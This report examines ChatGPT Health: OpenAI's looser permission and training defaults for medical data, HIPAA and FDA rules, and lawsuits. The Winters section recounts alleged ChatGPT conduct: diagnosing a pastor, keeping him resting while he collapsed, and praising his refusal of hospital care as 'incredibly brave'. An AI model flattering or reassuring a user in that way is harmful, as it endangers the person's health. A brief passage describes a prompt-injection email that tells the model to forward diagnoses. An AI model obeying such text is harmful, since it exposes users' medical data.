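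He had read that table salt, or sodium chloride, was harmful. He found plenty of advice on eating less sodium but none on eating less chloride, so he decided to cut out chloride as an experiment. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. Bromide builds up in the body and can cause psychosis. His blood bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per liter, more than 230 times the upper reference limit. He recovered over three weeks in the hospital and was still stable two weeks after he left.

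The patient told his doctors he had read on ChatGPT that bromide could replace chloride, but they never saw the conversation, and nobody has published it. They thought the answer probably referred to a substitution for another purpose, such as cleaning. It isn't known how he phrased the question, whether he mentioned food, or whether the answer included a warning. The doctors inferred from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0.

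They then asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride. ChatGPT included bromide in its answer and said that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know. This makes the man's account plausible but doesn't prove that ChatGPT recommended bromide as food. Live Science asked OpenAI about the case for its article *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, and a spokesperson pointed to OpenAI's terms, which say its services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition.

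A connected record would probably not have prevented the poisoning, since he had no medical history that would have prompted a warning. Once it included the hospital's test, the record might even have misled an assistant. The test showed a chloride of 126, above the upper limit of 108, because the method counts bromide as chloride. An assistant that accepted that result as accurate could have told him to eat even less salt.

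## September to December 2026: new rules on permission and data use

ChatGPT needs the user's permission to check a medical record during a chat about dinner. At the July launch, it asked each time before using connected data. The user could approve a single use or always allow access, which stopped the prompts. OpenAI promised not to train its foundation models on connected data or on conversations that used it, even if the user had left the model improvement setting on. It also promised not to use either to target ads.

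OpenAI changed its defaults for both permission and data use within four months. A user who connects a record now and keeps the default settings sees no prompt before routine use of the record, and OpenAI may train its models on the conversations.

### 14 September: fewer permission prompts

On 14 September, OpenAI announced that new Health connections would start with the permission setting the user had for ChatGPT's plugins in general, including those for email and calendars. There are four options:

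- Always ask
- Allow read actions
- Allow low-risk actions (the default)
- Allow all actions, which OpenAI marks as an elevated risk

By default, ChatGPT can use connected data whenever it seems relevant. It still asks before a sensitive action, such as emailing a running partner a training plan based on the data. "Allow read actions" presumably only lets ChatGPT look things up.

A new connection can therefore start with a looser setting than the user would have picked for medical data. Someone who once chose "Allow all actions" to save time with a calendar gets the same setting for their medical record until they change it under Settings > Plugins > Health. People who connected before 14 September should have kept their old setting, because the announcement covered only new connections. But the late-November version of OpenAI's help page no longer limits the rule to new connections, so they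 may want to check their setting.

OpenAI's reason was that more than 70% of Health users already let ChatGPT use their data without asking each time. (The separate 70% figure from July was about where early users had their health conversations.) Most users evidently don't want repeated prompts, though some may have chosen "always" just to get rid of the box. The figure is a weaker argument for changing the default, because in July anyone who disliked the prompts could stop them with one tap, but now a user who wants them has to know that the setting exists and find it.

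The new default has a medical advantage. If ChatGPT had to ask before checking health data, an impatient user with a peanut allergy might decline and get a recipe with peanuts.

Sending health data to someone else is riskier than reading it. Before ChatGPT takes an action in another plugin that could disclose health information, extra safeguards check that the sharing matches the user's request. ChatGPT may also ask for confirmation before some sensitive actions, but OpenAI doesn't list them. OpenAI runs red-team exercises, in which testers try to break the safeguards, but doesn't give the results. A typical attack would be an email with hidden instructions to forward the user's diagnoses.

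### 19 November: training on conversations

On 3 November, OpenAI's help page still repeated the July promise about training, but OpenAI narrowed it in the privacy notice of 19 November. It still doesn't train its foundation models on the data it syncs from a provider or a phone. But if the model improvement setting is on, it may now use conversations that refer to this data, "and content derived from it", to improve its models.

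Content derived from a medical record can repeat information from that record. Suppose ChatGPT tells the woman with high potassium, "Your potassium was 5.3, and you take lisinopril." OpenAI would not train on her synced record, but it could train on that sentence, which contains both the result and the drug. The notice doesn't define "content derived from it", which could include charts, summaries and timelines. It also doesn't specify whether OpenAI removes names, dates or values before training.

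The switch for this is "Improve the model for everyone", under Settings > Data controls. It is on by default, according to *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), an article on The AI Downside, a site devoted to criticism of AI. Users can also file a "Do not train on my content" request in OpenAI's privacy portal. Neither step removes data OpenAI has already used. The AI Downside also describes a September forum thread in which users reported that the switch had turned back on after an app update or a change of plan. OpenAI says it respects opt-outs, and several users in the EU said theirs had stayed off. These user reports are unverified, but checking the switch takes only a few seconds.

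The training switch covers the whole account. Before November, a user could let OpenAI train on chats about travel or cooking, while any chat that used the medical record stayed out automatically. Now the user has to turn training off for all chats to keep the health chats out. Locking a chat, a feature from October that hides it behind a PIN, doesn't change whether OpenAI can train on it.

OpenAI's stated reason is that it wants to "help make ChatGPT a more capable health assistant". It doesn't explain in the notice why it dropped the earlier promise, or whether the new rule covers conversations from before 19 November. It is also unclear whether OpenAI told existing users about the change directly. In the notice, it says only that it may send an email or notification after a material change.

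OpenAI introduced the new terms alongside a product launch, which made them easy to miss. Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Health To Mac, Android, And More Platforms* (2026), published two days before the notice, covered the planned expansion but did not mention training. Faisal's *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android* (2026) reports that OpenAI updated the notice alongside the launch and that conversations which refer to health data follow the user's training setting, but does not mention that this reversed a promise from July.

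### Dots and teenagers

With the November launch, OpenAI also began adding Health to dots, the always-on agents described in its *Introducing dots*. A dot works toward a goal between conversations, using its own cloud computer and the apps the user has connected. According to Faisal, it can use connected health data to offer reminders and suggestions. In September only adults on some of the most expensive plans could get a dot. On 2 December OpenAI extended dots to Plus subscribers worldwide (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*), but Health is still available only in the United States.

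The permission setting matters more with a dot than in a chat, where the user can usually tell from the answer that ChatGPT has used the record. A dot might read the record hours after the user last looked at the screen, and the Health help page describes no separate permission setting for dots. Dots do have some safeguards. They run on GPT-6 Astra, to which OpenAI has added monitoring that can pause a conversation if the agent seems to have misunderstood its instructions. In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot prepares a refund request but waits for the user's approval before starting it.

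Since late October, some Pro users in the United States have also been able to text their dot, which has the same memory and plugins as in the app. The texts go through Linq, an outside messaging company, so a text about a lab result could pass through Linq as well as OpenAI. OpenAI says it has tested the connection extensively for security weaknesses.

It isn't clear how many teenagers can use Health. Faisal gave the minimum age as 18, but the parental controls, already on OpenAI's help page by 3 November, are better evidence of who has access. Their wording suggests that Health is on unless a parent turns it off. The teenager can see the parent's choice but can't change it while the accounts are linked. Unlinking the accounts ends the restriction. Turning Health off doesn't delete existing chats, including anything ChatGPT has written in them about a test result.

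### Connected records and uploads compared

The terms in this table come from OpenAI's launch post, its help page for the January version, and its current notice and help page. The January terms for uploads applied inside the separate Health space.

| | January | July | December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission, connected record | Used when relevant, in the Health space only | ChatGPT asks each time unless the user chooses "always" | No prompt for routine use under the default |
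| Permission, upload | The user adds the file | The same | The same |
| Training, connected record | No, and not on Health chats | No, and not on chats that use it | Not on the record; on chats that refer to it, if the model improvement setting is on |
| Training, upload | No | Depends on the model improvement setting | The same |
| Advertising, connected record | No, and no ads in the Health space | No targeting from the record or chats that use it | No targeting from the record; no promise about the chats |
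| Advertising, upload | No | Not covered in the Health terms | The same |
| Memory, connected record | Separate memory for Health chats | Chats can create memories for use elsewhere; syncing alone doesn't | The same, and OpenAI may train on memories, depending on settings |
| Memory, upload | Separate memory for Health chats | Ordinary ChatGPT memory | The same |
| Deletion, connected record | Disconnecting deletes b.well's copy; chats and memories stay | Disconnecting deletes synced data within 30 days; chats stay | The same |
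| Deletion, upload | The user has to delete the chat | The same; the Health terms set no deadline | The same |

Between July and November, a chat that used a connected record was better protected from being used for training than a chat with an uploaded lab report. The same setting now determines the protection for both.

In the advertising row, the July promise covered conversations as well as the record, but the November notice and the current help page mention only synced data. OpenAI no longer makes a specific promise about using these conversations for ads, though it may have no plans to do so, and its general privacy policy may limit what it can do.

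If the woman with high potassium disconnects her hospital, OpenAI deletes the synced result within 30 days, but the chat that quotes it stays, and a memory that she takes lisinopril may stay too. She would have to delete both separately or request deletion through the privacy portal, which also covers data used in Health. None of these steps removes a conversation from a model that OpenAI has already trained on it.

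OpenAI suggests using Temporary Chat to keep a conversation from creating memories. But since 27 August, temporary chats haven't used plugins by default, so they can't draw on a connected record unless the user chooses the personalized version at the start of the chat. The user can't switch to it later.

OpenAI's current help page doesn't confirm that the original ban on training still covers chats from the January version. Most of the January help page ruled out training on Health chats, but its answer about HIPAA ruled it out only "by default".

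### Why HIPAA stops at the app

HIPAA protection depends on who holds the data. If a hospital hires a company to store its records, the two sign a business associate agreement, and the company takes on HIPAA duties. But when a patient asks the hospital to send a cholesterol result to ChatGPT, OpenAI is working for the patient, not the hospital, so there is no such agreement and HIPAA doesn't cover OpenAI's copy. The hospital's copy remains protected, and the hospital generally can't refuse the request just because it dislikes the app's privacy terms.

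In an interview with Harvard Law Today, *Does HIPAA protect what you tell ChatGPT?*, the Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen similarly explains that the patient takes information out of the health system and sends it to a company that HIPAA doesn't cover. OpenAI agrees that HIPAA doesn't apply to ChatGPT Health and won't sign a business associate agreement for it, but the company's products for hospitals and clinicians do support HIPAA compliance. HIPAA can therefore protect a lab result when a doctor opens it in one of those products, but not when the patient opens the same result in ChatGPT Health.

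No general federal privacy law fills the gap, as the privacy lawyer Andrew Crawford pointed out in Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026).

### What still applies

#### State health-data laws

OpenAI says in its notice that some information in Health may count as "Consumer Health Data" under Washington and Nevada laws. Washington's 2023 My Health My Data Act requires companies to get consent before collecting more health data than a requested service needs. Residents can also see their data and have companies delete it.

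Under the Washington law, a company that wants to use health data for a purpose it hasn't disclosed must first disclose the purpose and get affirmative consent. Consent has to be a clear opt-in, and agreeing to general terms of use isn't enough. The November switch was on by default, which looks like weak consent for someone who connected a record in July under a promise of no training. OpenAI could reply that improving the model is part of the service, or that its general privacy policy had already disclosed this purpose, and a court might accept either argument.

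Nevada's law is similar, but only the state can enforce it, whereas Washington residents can also sue. Some other states, including California, have general privacy laws with extra rules for health data. In states without such a law, users depend mostly on federal consumer protection law and OpenAI's own terms.

#### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including broken privacy promises. Its Health Breach Notification Rule covers health apps outside HIPAA that can combine records from several sources, and Health appears to fit that description. After a breach, the company has to tell affected users and the FTC, normally within 60 days. Sharing data without the user's authorization counts as a breach, even without a hack. In 2023 the drug-discount service GoodRx agreed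 to pay $1.5 million after the FTC accused it of sharing users' health information with companies such as Facebook and Google without telling the users.

These powers are better suited to punishing a company for breaking its promises than to stopping it from adopting weaker ones. The FTC has warned companies that applying looser terms to data they already hold may be unfair or deceptive, so OpenAI's legal risk depends largely on whether it trains on conversations from before 19 November. The company has disclosed what it may do with later conversations.

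#### Courts, police and company sales

OpenAI may disclose personal data to meet a legal obligation, to protect people's safety, to investigate violations of its terms, or as part of a business transaction such as a merger. HIPAA's limits on how a hospital may respond to a subpoena don't apply to OpenAI. Legal orders can also stop OpenAI from deleting data. In 2025 a federal court made OpenAI keep ChatGPT conversations for several months, including ones that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times.

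### The critics' case and OpenAI's

In the interview with Harvard Law Today, Cohen says people who share their records depend on the company's privacy rules, which can change. As an example, he says the genetic testing company 23andMe tried to apply changes to its terms retroactively. He thinks contract or fraud law might help in some cases, but that a record loses much of its federal protection when it leaves the hospital. The November notice supports his main point. People connected their records in July under a promise that applied regardless of their settings, and that promise lasted less than four months.

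Cohen also worries that attackers could steal the data, or that someone could use prompts to identify a person in it. Training makes the second risk more relevant, because language models occasionally repeat rare passages from their training data. A rare disease, a small town and a date of surgery could together identify an unnamed patient. The risk from any one conversation is probably very small, but under the July terms OpenAI had ruled out training on these conversations.

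Cohen also objects to how much people share. A doctor who refers a patient with a breast lump to a surgeon sends the scans, the pathology report and the relevant history, but not a psychiatric record from ten years ago. A connected record may include that record too. It may also contain prejudiced notes, such as one that describes a Black patient in severe pain from sickle cell disease as drug-seeking, and a model could repeat the judgment. The September default strengthens this objection, because ChatGPT can now draw on the record in many more chats without the user deciding each time. Cohen sees real value in round-the-clock answers when primary care is scarce and expensive, and he doesn't tell people to avoid chatbots, but he suggests asking whether the whole record is necessary.

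OpenAI's reply relies partly on encryption and on its promise not to sell personal data. It encrypts chats in storage and in transit, and adds an extra layer for connected data. This helps protect the data from thieves, but OpenAI's systems have to read the data to answer questions, so encryption doesn't restrict what the company itself does with it. The promise not to sell data did not change during the autumn.

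Training on many user corrections could plausibly make ChatGPT safer. When a user points out that it has relied on an old medication list, the conversation records the kind of error that Google's researchers found in their experiment with patient records. But OpenAI hasn't published evidence of how much these conversations would add to the physician feedback it already collects. Cohen contrasts chatbots with All of Us, a US government research program that holds health data from hundreds of thousands of volunteers under public terms, with stricter access for more sensitive data. A private company has no duty to share what it learns. Free users of ChatGPT get some of the benefit through improved models, but OpenAI decides how much.

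OpenAI's strongest argument is user control, since nobody has to connect anything and most of the July terms are still available. A user can set Health to "Always ask" and turn off "Improve the model for everyone", although the second step also withdraws all their other chats from training. The Health help page lists no setting that restores the July promise about ads for conversations that use the record.

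## Lawsuits and medical-device rules

OpenAI describes Health on its help page as a support for medical care that is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". It also invites users there to select a lab result to find out what it means. Both statements matter because, in US law, whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends people to use it for.

### Why intended use matters

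Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices, and the riskier ones usually need its permission before they go on sale. For example, a bathroom scale is a device if its maker sells it to warn heart-failure patients of fluid build-up, but not if the maker sells it for people watching their weight.

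A disclaimer helps a company but doesn't settle whether its product is a medical device. The FDA can also consider advertising, statements by company staff and the product's design. OpenAI's executives repeated the disclaimer at the July press briefing, Fierce Healthcare reported, and also cited the 99% figures for emergency care. Promoting how well a product identifies who needs an emergency department comes close to claiming a medical use.

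### Where FDA draws the lines

The 21st Century Cures Act, the law behind the immediate release of test results, also excluded several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device, including software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. FDA's general wellness guidance gives some additional leeway to low-risk products that link a healthy habit to a well-accepted benefit, such as exercise to a lower risk of heart disease. Most of what Health does with steps and sleep probably counts as general wellness.

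Another exclusion covers software that stores, transfers or displays lab results and general background about the test. It doesn't apply if the maker intends the software to "interpret or analyze" the results. A third exclusion covers clinical decision support software, which helps professionals make decisions about patients.

These rules can be applied to the woman with a potassium of 5.3 who takes lisinopril:

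| What the software tells the user | Likely position |
|---|---|
| "Potassium 5.3, interval 3.5–5.1, H" | Not a device, because it displays a result |
| "Nerves and muscles need potassium" | Not a device, because it is general background |
| To her doctor: "Lisinopril may be the cause; here is the guideline" | Not a device if the doctor can check the basis |
| To her: "Lisinopril is probably the cause, and a repeat test can wait" | Outside the exclusions, so it depends on intended use |
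| To her: "Halve your dose of lisinopril" | The clearest case for a device |

ChatGPT can produce the second and fourth of these in a single answer. That makes it hard to classify, because the rules were written for separate software functions.

### Does the decision-support exemption cover patients?

Software has to meet four conditions to qualify for the exemption:

1. It doesn't analyze a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a measuring device.
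2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's results or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It lets that professional check the basis for a recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

An ordinary lab result should meet the first two conditions. The FDA treats a single lab value as medical information, though it can treat a series of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. ChatGPT Health fails the third condition because its users are patients, and it therefore fails the fourth as well. A patient who asks ChatGPT for its reasons may get good ones, but most patients lack the training to judge them.

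In a 2019 draft, the FDA proposed not to enforce device rules for some low-risk programs that advise patients, which would have treated them more like software for professionals. It dropped that proposal from the final guidance in 2022. The January 2026 version loosens the policy only for professionals' software, for instance when a program gives a single recommendation because only one makes clinical sense. The FDA can't change the statute through guidance, and the statute limits the exemption to software for professionals.

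So the exemption doesn't protect Health, although it might protect ChatGPT for Clinicians. Health would be a device only if FDA concluded that OpenAI intends it for a medical purpose, and even then the agency could choose not to enforce the rules. General explanations of a test are safe under either reading. OpenAI has to rely much more on its disclaimer when ChatGPT tells a patient what probably caused her result and how long she can wait.

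### FDA's position in 2026

The FDA published its revised guidance on decision support and general wellness on 6 January 2026, the day before OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health. Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, said that companies could offer software without FDA regulation if it simply provides information. His remark suggests little interest in regulating chatbots, but it was general and not a decision about any product. It also leaves unclear when an explanation of someone's own blood test stops being simply information.

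FDA has looked more closely at chatbots for mental health. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*, the agency's Digital Health Advisory Committee is evaluating whether mental health tools built on generative AI are devices that need review before release. The committee's advice won't bind FDA. A tool sold as treatment for depression also has a much more obvious medical purpose than ChatGPT Health, but it raises a similar problem because it can produce almost any answer and its users are patients.

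### The Winters lawsuit

Lawyers for Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, signed a complaint against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, two days before the wider release of Health. The case is in a California state court in San Francisco and is separate from the State of Florida's suit against the company.

The alleged advice dates from 2025 and earlier, before Health existed. Winters used ordinary ChatGPT with GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired in February 2026. According to the complaint, Tech Justice Law's *Scott Winters v. OpenAI, Inc* (2026), he began with general questions in 2024 and later uploaded lab results and X-rays.

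In one exchange, in February 2025, Winters asked whether his result on a PSA test, a blood test for prostate problems, fitted his diagnosis of chronic prostatitis. ChatGPT replied that such levels were "not typically expected" with the nonbacterial form and offered to help with a treatment plan. The lawyers object that it didn't send him to a doctor, but they don't argue that its explanation was wrong.

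The more serious allegations begin in June 2025, when Winters had a dizzy spell and typed his blood pressure readings into ChatGPT. Four days later he had another while preaching. Emergency workers examined him and said he appeared stable. ChatGPT then told him he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and drew up a recovery plan that kept him mostly in a recliner. On 10 June he was too dizzy to stand and sent ChatGPT a photo from the floor. It explained how to get back to the chair but, according to the complaint, didn't tell him to get help. When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy not to go to the hospital, it called his choice "incredibly brave".

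In July he asked about tenderness in his groin, and ChatGPT said it was very likely not dangerous. On 13 July he went into intensive care with a massive pulmonary embolism, with clots in both lungs.

His doctors thought that lack of movement had brought on the embolism, but that smaller clots might have caused the earlier dizziness. If so, the clotting may have started before ChatGPT advised him to rest, and the main harm would be the weeks that passed before anyone found the clots. OpenAI could also point out that emergency workers found him stable. The public account of the conversations comes from Winters's lawyers, who chose which messages to quote.

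#### What he wants from the court

Winters seeks damages and several court orders. One would make OpenAI pause its consumer health products, including ChatGPT Health, until independent auditors find them safe. Another would make ChatGPT end a conversation when the user needs immediate medical help. A third would require it to refuse questions about diagnosis and treatment, with no way around the refusal. Depending on its wording, that order could stop ChatGPT from telling anyone what might cause a potassium level of 5.3.

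The argument for a pause is weaker than the account of what happened to Winters. His lawyers say ChatGPT Health is built on GPT-4o's architecture, but the January version ran on a GPT-5 model when Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it. The lawyers also rely on that test's finding that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of more than half of emergencies, but this finding came from only four cases.

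Part of the complaint is relevant to Health, though. Winters's lawyers say that ChatGPT advised him to see a professional less often as he relied on it more, and someone with a chronic illness and a connected record might well consult ChatGPT for years. ArentFox Schiff notes that OpenAI has acknowledged its safeguards can "degrade" in long conversations. The Mount Sinai test couldn't detect this because the researchers opened a new chat for every question.

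The legal theories are largely untested. Winters argues that GPT-4o was a defective product and that OpenAI practiced medicine without a license. He also invokes a California law against AI systems that imply they have a health care license. According to the complaint, that law took effect around 1 January 2026, months after the events, so it may not apply to them.

#### OpenAI's reply and the state of the case

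OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said ChatGPT is not a doctor and should never be a substitute for medical care, according to a Reuters story published by ARY News as *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026). He added that treating chatbots as "the whole story" behind medical decisions oversimplifies the problem and could keep people from useful tools. Pusateri was speaking to the press, not presenting a legal defense.

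ArentFox Schiff reports that the court has since joined the case to other suits about ChatGPT. The coordinated proceeding began with twelve cases in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Coordination puts related cases before one judge but doesn't decide whether any of the claims are true. There is no known ruling on the request to pause Health, and OpenAI extended the feature to more devices in November.

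The family of Sam Nelson, a student who died of an overdose after asking ChatGPT about drugs, asked for a pause in May, before Winters did. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* reports OpenAI's response that Nelson's conversations took place on a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available.

### The states' claims about medical advice

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They allege several harms, including dangerous medical advice (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Florida made a similar allegation in June, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

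The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that ChatGPT was safe, and also of falsely calling it "trustworthy and reliable". They can therefore treat the medical advice as a misleading-marketing issue, without showing that ChatGPT is a device or that it practiced medicine. A disclaimer may help OpenAI less here, because the states can contrast it with the company's more confident statements. In its published reply, quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI mostly discusses protections for young users. It also says that no system can be perfect and that it wants to work with states on industry-wide rules.

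### Should FDA regulate lab explanations?

Supporters of regulation can argue that patients act on what ChatGPT tells them, whatever the help page says. A woman who reads that her potassium result can wait may not call her doctor. She can't easily check the answer, and no clinician sees it first. Congress limited the decision-support exemption to professionals for the same reasons. Winters's lawyers want safety evaluations before release, like those for medical devices. They also point to OpenAI's October 2025 ban on using its services for personalized medical advice without a licensed professional, which came ten weeks before the company announced ChatGPT Health.

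Device rules could require OpenAI to show how well the feature works with connected records before releasing it, and to report serious injuries afterwards. A good test would have to include real users, because testing only the model would miss most of the problem found in an Oxford study cited by ArentFox Schiff. In that study, which had more than 1,200 participants, chatbots correctly diagnosed 94% of cases when researchers gave them all the details, but people who used the chatbots themselves chose the right course of action less than half the time, no better than with a web search.

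One argument against FDA regulation is that ChatGPT's explanation may contain only what a medical textbook or website would, and nobody needs FDA's permission to publish those. People will also keep getting their results before they hear from a doctor, and if ChatGPT can't explain them, many will search the web or ask a different chatbot. Regulating only ChatGPT Health could make the advice worse, since patients could still paste a result into an ordinary chat without the medication list that would help explain it.

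Delay can also harm patients. Nobody has published the real numbers for Health, but suppose that, of 1,000 people with an abnormal result and no doctor to ask, an explanation leads 100 more to seek care and wrongly reassures 20 who would otherwise have gone. A pause would protect those 20 but leave the other 100 without care. Frequent reviews could also leave patients with older models, because OpenAI changed the default models twice between July and October. FDA can approve a plan for some future changes in advance, but replacing the whole model would be difficult to cover in such a plan.

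OpenAI's Ashley Alexander argued at the July briefing that not everyone can get good care or get it in time. Someone who waits two months for an appointment, or can't afford one, has more to gain from an immediate explanation than someone who can message a doctor, but is also less likely to have a wrong answer corrected. Alexander gave no figures on whether people with poor access to care do better with ChatGPT.

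The access argument is convincing against a general pause or a ban on answering medical questions, but it is much weaker against making OpenAI publish its test results and report serious harm, since neither requirement would take the feature away from anyone. The FDA could also leave general explanations alone and focus on answers that tell a patient what caused a result or how urgently to act. That distinction would be hard to enforce in a chat, where a patient can move from one kind of question to the other with a single follow-up.
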